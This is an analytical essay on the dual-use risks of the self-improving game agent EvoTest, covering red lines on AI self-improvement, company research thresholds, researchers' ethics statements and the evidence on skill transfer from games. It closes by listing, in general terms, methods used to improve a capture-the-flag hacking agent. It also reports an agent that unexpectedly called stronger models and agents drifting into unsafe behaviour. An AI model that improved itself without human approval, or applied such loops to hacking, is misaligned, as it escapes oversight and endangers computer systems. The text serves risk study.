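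The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 trying to slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. This idea, called differential technological development, shifts attention from whether a technology has harmful uses to the order in which harmful and protective abilities arrive. A method with obvious misuses might still be worth publishing if it helped defenders first.

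He and colleagues begin to make such an argument when they write that understanding and measuring test-time learning is a step towards safer AI. The point has some merit, since anyone responsible for an agent that changes during use would want to know how fast it changes, and their set-up of repeated attempts at the same task provides a way to find out. It also helps that EvoTest keeps its lessons in readable text.

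The experiments provide little support, however. They measure how many points the agents earn, not whether the agents become more cautious, more honest or easier to correct. The paper contributes a benchmark and a method for doing well on it, and only the benchmark has much claim to be protective. Even that claim is mixed, because He and colleagues designed the benchmark to "measure and drive progress" in agents that learn quickly. People who want to improve such agents can use it at least as easily as people who want to monitor them.

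On this test, EvoTest looks like a contribution to general ability, with possible safety benefits that nobody has yet measured. One could object that general ability also helps people defend software. The same loop might help a company find the holes in its own software before an attacker does, and OpenAI says advanced cybersecurity skills can both protect vulnerable systems and create new attacks. Whether defenders or attackers benefit more would then depend on who adopts the method first and how quickly they can act on what it finds. A defender has to repair every serious hole and get customers to install the repairs, while an attacker needs only one that is still open. But the defender has the source code and permission to test it as often as they like.

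The differential test is hard to apply in advance because it requires predicting what would have happened without the paper, separately for attackers and defenders. It is more useful for choosing between projects. For example, a team with the EvoTest code could spend its next six months on raising scores or on detecting unsafe rewrites, and detecting unsafe rewrites is clearly the better choice under the test.

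### Limits on self-improvement

The tests so far would apply to any technology. Scientists and companies have also proposed limits specifically for AI that improves itself.

In March 2024, leading scientists and governance experts from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The resulting statement had 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. One of the statement's five "red lines" rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'*.

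EvoTest crosses this line if people have to approve each change, but not if approving the process as a whole is enough. The experimenters approved the process by starting it, and they helped by writing the Evolver's instructions, but nobody approves the individual rewrites between the fifty attempts. If each change needs approval, an office assistant that saves a note about how its user likes reports formatted also crosses the line.

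That consequence is a good reason to reject the literal reading. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presents the red lines as a way to avert catastrophe and warns that the risks could grow as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence. Its signatories were presumably not thinking of an agent that learns to pick up a pistol in *Detective*. But the wording sets no minimum level of ability, so it can't show how capable an agent must be before concern is warranted.

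The leading AI companies do set minimum levels. They apply them mainly to a model's ability to carry out or accelerate AI research.

| Company and level | What would reach it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
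| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation | Extensive logging, security research, alignment assessments and outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Research abilities that could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks | Security measures, and a safety case before external or high-risk internal use |

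Anthropic's doubling is more demanding than it may sound. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiplied effective resources by nine in a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' progress into one and multiply them by 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

A text-game agent is nowhere near any of these levels. It does no AI research, and a higher score on *Zork1* doesn't speed up research at any laboratory. But Google DeepMind tests its models with scaffolding and other additions to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. A better way of rewriting configurations, even one developed on text games, could therefore bring an existing model closer to a threshold without changing its weights. The company would detect that change only if it included the method in its tests.

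They also depend heavily on the companies' own judgement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no external evaluators. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's policy, similarly finds limited external accountability. The rules also keep changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains the thresholds in the table.

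The thresholds may also be close. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached an earlier, less demanding level for AI research. OpenAI says its agents now do three days of work for every one its human researchers do, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, describes a plan to build an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop", a looser aim than the explicit approval the Beijing signatories wanted.

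The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to establish where routine development ends and recursive self-improvement begins. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the shift will be gradual, and experts disagree on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the institute's Krystal Jackson considers which set-ups call for stronger safeguards.

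A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, helps to place EvoTest. They write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, I is the mechanism that makes the change, and k counts the rounds. Recursive self-improvement requires I to improve as well, whereas EvoTest's Evolver and selection rule stay fixed.

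EvoTest therefore falls on the routine side of the line. Its improved Actor does contribute to the next improvement, because it gets further into the game and gives the Evolver more to learn from, but the Evolver is no better at using that material. *Meta-TTL* is closer to the line because it also rewrites the improvement instructions. The distinction is useful because it depends on how a system works and can flag a risky design before the system is very capable. On its own, though, it would flag a toy program that rewrites its own improvement rules and miss a powerful agent that improves by a fixed rule.

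### Applications and general methods

Much of the disagreement between these tests comes from what they are applied to. The life-sciences policy and the export lists cover particular applications or items, so they exclude a text-game agent regardless of how it learns. The Beijing red line covers self-improvement in general, with no exception for games. The result of the marginal test depends on which application someone chooses, since there is no harm to measure in *Detective* but there may be a great deal in hacking.

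Each approach is reasonable for a different part of the research. The application is a good guide to the risk from the experimental run, but it doesn't show much about the risk from the published method, because anyone who downloads the code can apply it to something else.

A general learning method improves performance on many tasks that provide a score. Some harmful tasks provide scores, so such a method could probably improve performance on at least one of them. If that is enough to make research dual-use, then every general learning method qualifies, including backpropagation, the procedure used to train almost all modern neural networks. A conference that applied this definition would have to flag a large share of its papers, and reviewers could not use the flag to decide which ones deserved attention.

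One reply is to accept the conclusion but treat the dual-use label as a reason to start an assessment. The response could then depend on what the assessment finds. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which abilities of its models to track: a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, sufficient severity, a net new outcome, and harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A plausible route from EvoTest to some harm is easy to describe, for example through hacking. But nothing in the game experiments suggests harm on that scale, and it is uncertain whether the outcome would be net new. An assessment with these results would justify further testing but not a ban on publication.

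General methods also differ in how widely they apply. EvoTest works best when each attempt takes little time and money, the task can restart from the same state, and a reliable score arrives often. A private copy of a piece of software can meet those conditions, since an attacker can crash and restart it repeatedly. Deceiving a particular bank employee doesn't meet them, because the employee may become suspicious after the first attempt. Growing a pathogen provides feedback, but the process is slow and expensive. These conditions leave a much shorter list of likely misuses than anyone could draw up for backpropagation.

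The list could grow as simulations improve. An attacker might practise on a simulated bank employee, although success there wouldn't guarantee success with a real one. The list is still a more useful basis for judgement than generality alone, because researchers can check the conditions for each kind of harm.

The phrase "in the distant future" makes most sense if the danger begins at some level of ability that self-improving agents have not yet reached. It doesn't fit the broadest definition, under which EvoTest had dual-use potential as soon as its code went online, or the narrowest, under which EvoTest will never have any. How far off that level of ability is depends on the harmful task, and it may already be close for tasks as easy to repeat and score as hacking.

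## What researchers say about their own work, and surveys of the field

When one team described the risks of its work, its forecast was "in the distant future." Few other researchers who build or test self-improving agents used similar words when they had to describe the risks of theirs.

### Six ethics statements

Two of the papers are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can change any of its own code while it runs, including the code that makes the changes. The agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits its own program and tests each new version on programming problems.

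The other three appeared in 2026. In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use software tools, such as functions that look up flights, and adjusted the training hints based on the agents' latest mistakes. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies misevolution in agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable "skills". In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to attempt a task and to write a "playbook" of tips for its next attempt.

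The table compares their statements, and related safety passages in the two Gödel papers, with the one on EvoTest.

| Work | Risk acknowledged | Reason for thinking it small or acceptable | Safeguards described | When harm is expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Unpredictable behaviour and harmful outputs | Current models remain controllable | Proposals for a sandbox and for limits on what the agent may change | As models become more capable |
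| Zhang and colleagues | Agents could help people write harmful code, and self-edits could make agents unsafe | Benefits outweigh risks, and current models are limited | Sandbox, time limits, limited network access, a record of every change, restricted release | No date, but concern grows with ability |
| He and colleagues | Dual-use potential | Early work, confined to a game | The sandboxed game | In the distant future |
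| Hu and colleagues | People can misuse more capable agents | Public benchmarks, no real customers | None against misuse | No date |
| Mao and colleagues | People could use the diagnostic procedures to reproduce the harm | None given | Sandbox, invented identities, fake passwords, network addresses that lead nowhere | No date, but the topic "is" dual-use now |
| Kim and colleagues | Agents could improve with less human oversight | Playbooks stay with one task, depend on a verifier and are reset | The same limits, plus a sandbox with no access to outside systems | When people use such training in open-ended software |

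Only He and colleagues place the harm far in the future. Yin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues link it to how capable the models are, and Kim and colleagues link it to the setting in which people use the method. Those conditions are more useful than a vague date because readers can check whether they hold. For example, a reader can judge whether the warning in *Gödel Agent* has become relevant by looking at how capable current models are.

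The statements also differ in the kinds of harm they cover. Yin and colleagues write about accidents and do not mention misuse, Hu and colleagues write mainly about misuse, and Zhang and colleagues discuss both at length. So a short statement may leave out a risk because its authors judged it small or were thinking about something else.

The ethics statement in *Gödel Agent* discusses unpredictable behaviour only as a possibility, but the paper's results contain an example. Without restrictions, the agent scored 91% on a set of multilingual mathematics problems, compared with 64% for a version limited to GPT-3.5. Yin and colleagues found that the unrestricted agent's higher scores came mainly from asking stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for help on some tasks. They had not planned this approach, and they present it as a sign of the agent's potential. The agent had a tool for calling other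 models, and nothing harmful happened.

In their statement, Yin and colleagues write that self-modification "should occur in an isolated sandbox", but do not say whether their own experiments used one, although the agent could run Python code and system commands. The EvoTest statement does describe where its experiments took place.

### The sandbox as a reason and as a safeguard

Five of the six teams mention a sandbox, but they use it differently. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as a way to limit what agents can do to the computer they run on, and they treat publication as a separate problem. In their release plan, they leave out any component that gives an agent elevated access to a system, turn sandboxing on by default, and discourage people from running the agents without it or using them for security-sensitive work. Someone with the code could ignore these measures, but the plan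 at least addresses what happens after the experiment.

By contrast, He and colleagues cite the sandbox as a reason to consider their research harmless, but the sandbox limits only the experiment, not what people do with the published method.

The same gap appears in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, which is otherwise more direct about the danger. Mao and colleagues write that someone could misuse their procedures to reproduce the problem they study, and that all tasks "therefore" run in isolated sandboxes with fake secrets. These precautions are sensible for the experiment, but they don't restrict a reader who copies the procedures from the paper or the public code. Mao and colleagues say they intend the procedures for authorised testing, but this is only a request.

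Kim and colleagues come closest to describing a safeguard with stated limits. They write that the risk is bounded "in our setting", list what bounds it, and add that more open-ended uses would need additional scoping and monitoring. Readers can use the list to consider which limits would still hold in another task.

During training, the software reset each playbook to its starting state every third time the task came up. But in the final tests, the model made eight attempts at each task and kept its playbook throughout. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the average best score rose from 0.67 after three attempts to 0.81 after eight. Some of that gain comes from having more tries, and the tests still ran in a sandbox, so nobody was at risk. But a developer can switch off the resets, and one who wants higher scores has a reason to do so.

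EvoTest has some of the same limits. Its walkthroughs apply to a single game, and it uses the game's own score to measure whether a change helped. Given these limits, He and colleagues could have made a similar argument, which would have been stronger than the argument from the sandbox alone because it concerns how the agent learns. However, EvoTest builds on its configuration across all fifty attempts, with no scheduled resets.

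The contrast between "distant future" and "less human oversight" does not simply reflect a change of mind in the field between the two papers, because the teams and their concerns are different. He and colleagues write about dual use, whereas Kim and colleagues write about people losing track of how agents change. The later method also retrains the model's weights, which EvoTest does not change.

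Kim and colleagues gave the more direct warning, but they worked with weaker models. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, while the EvoTest experiments used some of the leading commercial models of 2025. The wording of an ethics statement is therefore a poor guide to how powerful the system is.

### How much weight the statements can bear

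An ethics statement usually combines facts about the experiment with forecasts and value judgements. The researchers are the best source for the facts, such as which commands their agents could run, and other people can check much of this against the code. The researchers have less of an advantage in predicting how others will use the work. When they conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks, they are judging a project they have already decided to publish.

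Researchers are also writing for reviewers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement on its possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the official guidance was limited, though it included a note for theoretical work with no foreseeable effect on society. Researchers who call their work "foundational", as the EvoTest team does, make a similar argument.

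*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes how the conference enforced the rule. Reviewers checked whether a paper addressed its broader impact adequately, but could not reject it for its impact statement alone. They could also flag ethical concerns, but the organisers sent a flagged paper to ethics advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. Of the thirteen papers that reached the advisers, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

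The ethics review clearly mattered for those 13 papers, since 11 were rejected or had to change. But the conference had thousands of submissions, and this small count cannot be used to estimate how many others carried risks, because papers with weak technical reviews never reached the advisers and reviewers could flag only the concerns they noticed.

The early evidence on the statements themselves is also thin. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* cites an initial analysis of 35 statements, which identified weaknesses in them and recommended better ways to anticipate harm. The statements came from papers that were online before the conference published its proceedings, and these may differ from the rest.

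A requirement like this encourages researchers to acknowledge risk briefly and then reassure the reader, because leaving risk out looks careless and describing a grave danger invites further review. The EvoTest paragraph on dual use has this form, though it may still be sincere. Its four sentences are weak evidence of how carefully the team considered the risk, since a team that had barely considered it might write the same thing as one that had thought hard about a harmless project.

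The six papers can't show what is typical of the field, because they are not a random sample and comparing ethics statements leaves out researchers who did not write one. The comparison does show that a team working on self-improving agents could describe the risks in more detail and still publish.

### What researchers say when asked

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the answers don't affect whether a paper is accepted. For *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing, which is getting computers to handle human language. The survey ran from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

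About 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% said they took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Respondents who considered misuse did so mostly when choosing a project and when writing it up, and less often after submitting or publishing the paper. Yet Kaffee and colleagues note that harms are often easier to identify once there is a finished product.

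The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was choosing tasks that seemed unlikely to lead to harm. One respondent described these as "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". Text adventures are a niche task, but EvoTest's learning method is general.

These percentages are rough. Of the 256 people who started the survey, 48 finished it, most of them in Europe or North America. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 77% would be about 12 points either way. This sample was not random, because respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey on Twitter, Reddit or a mailing list. People who complete a questionnaire on dual use probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the share of the whole field that took no precautions may have been higher than a third.

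Kaffee and colleagues defined dual use as intentional, malicious reuse, which excludes accidents. Their survey therefore doesn't show whether researchers worried that an agent might develop unsafe behaviour by itself.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deals directly with the long-term development that He and colleagues have in mind. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for it in August and September 2025, shortly before the EvoTest paper appeared. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four previously had, and most of the others were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

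The people interviewed were strongly concerned, but their answers can't show how common that concern is across the profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 157 did not take part. The share of all invited researchers who held the concern could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 157 shared it, to 97%, if all of them did. The selection also favoured people interested in the topic. Seven participants were found by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through recommendations and contacts, some from a training programme in AI safety. The interviewers tried to counter this by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

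Some of the counts also depend on how the team sorted the answers. In their summary, Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. In the detailed results, 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer. The 17 in the summary may include some of those six. If the prediction is right, public records will miss some of the most important uses of published methods, because those uses will take place inside companies.

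Participants disagreed about timelines and about whether regulators should set red lines, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Nearly all favoured measures to increase transparency. The company researchers see unreleased systems, so they may know more about how close automation is, but they also work in places where many colleagues expect it.

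Seventeen participants described a similar route to automated research, in which AI gets better at programming, takes over larger parts of research projects, and eventually runs whole projects without help. This route does not include text games. *Darwin Gödel Machine* is much closer to it, since its agent practises programming and uses that skill to edit itself. The interviews therefore support concern about where the field is heading, but they do not show that practice on *Detective* or *Zork1* brings automated research closer. That depends on whether skills learned in games carry over to work such as programming, which researchers can measure directly.

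## Training experiments: what carries over from games to other tasks

Practice in a game could affect an agent's other work in two ways. Training can change the model's weights, which the model then uses for every later task. Or the agent can write down what it learned as rules, memories or advice, and someone can give that text to an agent doing a different task. EvoTest uses only the second method. Most of the experiments in which game practice improved other skills used the first, so they are weak evidence about EvoTest unless someone also retrains its backbone model, as He and colleagues suggest for later work.

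### Games that change the weights

The usual way to train a model on games is reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares the rewards. In one common version, the software uses this comparison to assign each attempt an "advantage".

A = R − R̄

where R is the reward for that attempt and R̄ is the average for the group. If an attempt earns 0.5 and the group averages 0.3, A is 0.2, and training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt slightly more likely. That includes the reasoning before each move. A habit such as checking every option before choosing can therefore become more common, along with moves that are useful only in the game.

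In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare training on games with training on other tasks. They built more than 360 game tasks, from Snake to dungeon exploration, that show the scene as a grid of text characters. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 of these tasks. On new levels of the same games, its average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also trained one copy of the model on 100 maths problems and another on 100 programming problems.

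All the versions then answered 3,100 automatically generated puzzles from *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025). The original model got 56.04% right, the programming-trained model 58.98%, the maths-trained model 62.29% and the game-trained model 63.48%.

The game-trained model's lead over the maths-trained model is fragile. It was 1.19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02, when the models could write up to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. With limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the maths-trained model did better, and at 16,000 the difference was inconclusive. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each version only once, so the interval doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The maths model also practised on the same 100 problems throughout, while the games kept producing new levels, so variety may have helped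 as much as the subject did.

The gain over the original model is more reliable because it appeared at all four token limits. It also extended beyond games. Eight of the 31 puzzle types in the test were games, and the score on the other 23 rose by 9.59 points at the 8,000-token limit.

Some of the gain may come from the model solving much the same problems in fewer tokens, and so finishing more answers within the token limit. At the highest limit, the original model hit the limit on 22.55% of its answers, compared with 6.54% after game training, and the average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. This can't explain why games did better than maths, since maths training also reduced the number of unfinished answers.

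The gains also did not clearly extend to harder, more practical tests. On competition maths, where the model could write up to 65,500 tokens, its score barely changed, from 78.55% to 78.42%. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real software, the score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one version and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

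### Other games, other gains

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on text-based games, though not text adventures. Each model played noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, and learned only from who won. Across eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 39.5% to 49.6%. The smaller model improved less when it instead learned by imitating 25,000 games from a stronger model, reaching only 39.7%.

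However, both were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has, gained only 2.0 points. It belongs to a different model family, which may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that the base models' larger gains came partly from learning to work through a question and give a clear answer. The commercial models in the EvoTest experiments could already do that.

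Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a better control in *Play to Generalize*. They used two games, Snake and one about judging how far an object had been rotated, to train a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images. Its average score on three sets of maths problems with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, about the same as the 50.1% for a model trained on maths data. To test whether the content of the game mattered, they repeated the Snake training with random moves marked as correct. On a broader set of tests, the model scored 49.1% before training, 49.4% after training on random answers and 62.3% after training on real ones. So the extra training alone was not enough, and the model had to learn something about playing well.

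About 70% of that broader gain came from arithmetic questions about pictures of blocks, which are similar to tracking objects on a board. The training prompts also included hints, such as to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without them, the broader score was 59.5%, so the hints helped but were not the main cause of the gain. Training on a text-only version of Snake did almost as well, at 59.6%, so the gains did not depend on images.

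*lmgame-Bench* (2025) shows the limits of transfer most clearly. In it, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small versions of either Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, or Tetris. The table gives the model's scores on other tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, shown as a 2D layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a 1D layout | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
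| Stacking blocks, described in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Finding products in a simulated online shop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School maths problems | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The first three rows are versions of the same planning problem, and Sokoban training helped only when the problem was presented as a layout. The model may have become better at reading grids without becoming much better at planning. The gain on the shopping task is more surprising, because shopping doesn't resemble pushing boxes. But both involve acting over several turns, and the tests used the same style of prompt as the training, so familiarity with that routine could account for part of the gain. Database queries are the only programming task in the table, and training on either game made the model worse at them.

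Stojanovski and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on game puzzles. Its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 45.6% and its score on a group of pattern and cognition tasks rose from 11.6% to 24.7%, but it got slightly worse at abstract grid puzzles. In a related experiment, training on some games raised the score on an unfamiliar game from zero to only 3.3%. Oddly, practice on games helped much more with algebra than with another game. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the model learned to satisfy several constraints at once. Another possibility is that it learned general habits of answering, which help most on problems it could nearly solve already.

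### Lessons that carry over as text

He et al. describe EvoTest's lessons as brittle, and each EvoTest session covers a single game. Two other systems come closer to testing whether written lessons transfer.

In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) gave an agent a list of possible actions but no rules. Every five attempts, the agent updated a rulebook describing how the game worked and a playbook of strategy advice. In Minesweeper, for example, it worked out that a number on the board is the count of neighbouring mines. After training, it won up to 54% of its Minesweeper games, compared with 26% for an untrained model that had been told the rules.

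Wang and colleagues then tested an agent trained on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, on Minesweeper. It won 46.9% of the time, not far below the rate of the agent trained on Minesweeper itself. The agent kept the model weights changed by its Frozen Lake training but not the rules it had written there, and it wrote new rules from its experience in Minesweeper. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent transferred an ability to learn and plan, not its knowledge of particular rules.

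The 26% baseline is for a model that knew the rules but did not keep a playbook. A better baseline would be an untrained model that wrote its own rulebook and playbook in Minesweeper, because it would show how much of the 46.9% came from training on Frozen Lake and how much from taking notes during Minesweeper. If note-taking explained most of it, very little would have transferred between the games.

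Microsoft researchers have tried to make the text itself reusable. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoLib, which keeps the model's weights fixed and builds a shared library as the agent works through different problems. Some entries are procedures, such as a short program or a series of steps, and others are warnings about common mistakes. When a new entry resembles an old one, the model tries to merge them into something more general. EvoLib's library resembles the library of general skills that He and colleagues proposed as an extension of EvoTest.

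EvoLib also keeps track of which entries help. Part of an entry's weight is its average "future information gain", which for a single problem is

log(average score with the entry) − log(average score without it)

Suppose that attempts using an entry average 0.6 and attempts without it average 0.4. The gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio, about 0.41, and the system becomes more likely to use that entry again. An entry that helped with only one problem loses influence as it fails to help with others. EvoTest plays one game per session, so it has no comparable way to filter out what helps in only one game.

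With o4-mini as the model, EvoLib raised the success rate on a set of planning puzzles from 62.8% to 72.8%. On ScienceWorld, a text environment in which agents carry out school science experiments, the success rate rose from 53.3% to 57.4%. The agent attempted each task only once, so these gains had to come from written lessons that carried over from earlier tasks to new ones.

The form of the lessons matters a great deal. When the agent received records of its past attempts instead of lessons, its success rate on the planning puzzles fell to 39.4%, far below its score with no memory. EvoTest's prompts fall between a raw record and a general lesson, so giving an agent the *Detective* walkthrough for an unrelated task could lower its performance.

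But Xu and colleagues reused EvoLib's lessons only within a collection of similar tasks, and did not test whether lessons from ScienceWorld help with programming, or the reverse. They write that it is unclear how well the approach would work in other domains. The evidence for transfer through text is therefore much narrower than the evidence for transfer through weights.

Written lessons are easy to inspect and edit, but also easy to pass on. Someone can copy a useful set of lessons into an agent that runs on a different model, whereas altered weights work only in the model they belong to.

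Unlike EvoTest, EvoLib does not need a game's score, because the model judges its own work, for example by writing tests for its programs. Although these judgements were quite unreliable on one set of programming tasks, EvoLib raised the success rate there from 29.7% to 40.8%. Making many attempts and choosing the one that looked best reached 37.2%, so the library accounts for only part of the gain. Xu and colleagues expect the method to work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

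### From better reasoning to dangerous abilities

None of these game-training experiments tested hacking or weapons-related skills, so any conclusion about harm is indirect. Breaking into a computer takes knowledge of particular software, the ability to use tools, and persistence over many steps, and puzzles about algebra or block pictures measure little of that.

The programming tests are more relevant and mildly reassuring. Game training did not clearly improve software repair in *GlyphBench*, and it lowered the score for database queries in *lmgame-Bench*. But these were small models, and the one in *GlyphBench* repaired fewer than one in ten faults before training. At that success rate, a modest improvement in the underlying skill may not show up in the score. The shopping result is a reason for some caution, because a real intrusion, like the shopping task, requires an agent to act,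 read the response and adjust.

Games are even less likely to supply knowledge for weapons work, since poker and Snake contain no chemistry or biology, but they might help a model use what it already knows. After poker training alone, the smaller model in *SPIRAL* scored 37.0% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, up from 30.6%. Guessing would score about 25%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the earlier test included worked examples in the prompt. If the gain is real, the model must have made better use of facts it had already learned. A more knowledgeable model might improve in the same way on dangerous questions, though answering such questions is very different from doing the laboratory work.

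The marginal risk also looks small because someone who wants better reasoning can more easily get a similar or greater improvement by downloading a larger model than by training one on games. In *GlyphBench*, replacing the 4-billion-parameter model with a 27-billion-parameter one that had not been trained on the games raised the average score by 0.436 across 303 game tasks. Training the small model raised its average by 0.307 on the 100 tasks it practised, though the two sets of tasks differ.

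Larger models may gain less from games than smaller ones because they may already have the habits that games teach. But they may also gain more because they may have more knowledge to use with those habits. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) provide some evidence that a large model can still learn broadly from a small amount of practice. They trained a model with about a trillion parameters on 1,700 programming tasks, and it improved on all six outside programming tests. On one test of command-line work, which includes some security tasks, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%.

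That result shows transfer between programming tasks, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. But Mehta and colleagues also cite earlier work by their group in which practice on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a software repair score from 20.5% to 26.3%, so practice outside programming can improve programming. Office work with several tools is much closer to programming than *Zork1* is. Game training failed to help a small model with software repair, but that doesn't show that it would fail with a large one.

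### A direct test

A direct experiment would start with four identical copies of a model. Researchers would train one on games, one on the same games with random rewards, and one on maths, using the same amount of computing for each, and leave the fourth unchanged. They would then test all four on hacking challenges in an isolated network and on questions about dangerous biology.

If the model trained with real rewards did better than the one trained with random rewards, learning to play would be the likely cause. The comparison with maths would show whether training on games creates more risk than training on maths, which few people consider dangerous. The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times and use models of different sizes, including at least one that already solves some of the hacking challenges.

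Testing whether EvoTest's prompts help with other tasks would take much less compute because it requires no retraining. Researchers could give an agent the final prompt from fifty attempts at *Library* and compare its results on the hacking challenges with those it gets using its usual prompt. They should also test a prompt containing only the general advice from the Evolver's instructions, since people wrote that advice and any improvement it produces would not come from playing the game.

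The number of challenges would also matter. On 500 software-repair problems, Creus Castanyer and colleagues could measure the effect of game training to within about 2.4 points. With only 40 hacking challenges and similar success rates, the margin would be about 8.5 points. That is larger than the whole gain on *Reasoning Gym*, so finding no difference would be only weak reassurance.

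## Experiments that use the same improvement loop for hacking

Someone who wants a better hacking agent can run an improvement loop directly on hacking tasks, so they don't need skills from games to carry over. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, tried this in May 2025, five months before the EvoTest paper appeared. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, they tested how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an existing hacking agent without a stronger model or any other outside help.

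### The Princeton experiment

The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant must find a short piece of text, called the flag, hidden in something like an encrypted file or a deliberately flawed program. Only someone who has solved the task is likely to have the flag, so software can check the answer.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters that anyone can download. Its main tasks came from picoCTF, a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues started with 100 of them and removed ten that the agent couldn't have solved, mostly because they relied on servers that no longer ran. They split the rest into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. They then tried five ways of improving the agent:

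- attempting the same task again from the start
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure
- retraining the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, the code that controls how it plans and uses tools

Retraining and workflow redesign require practice on the development tasks, while the other three work directly on the task the attacker wants to solve.

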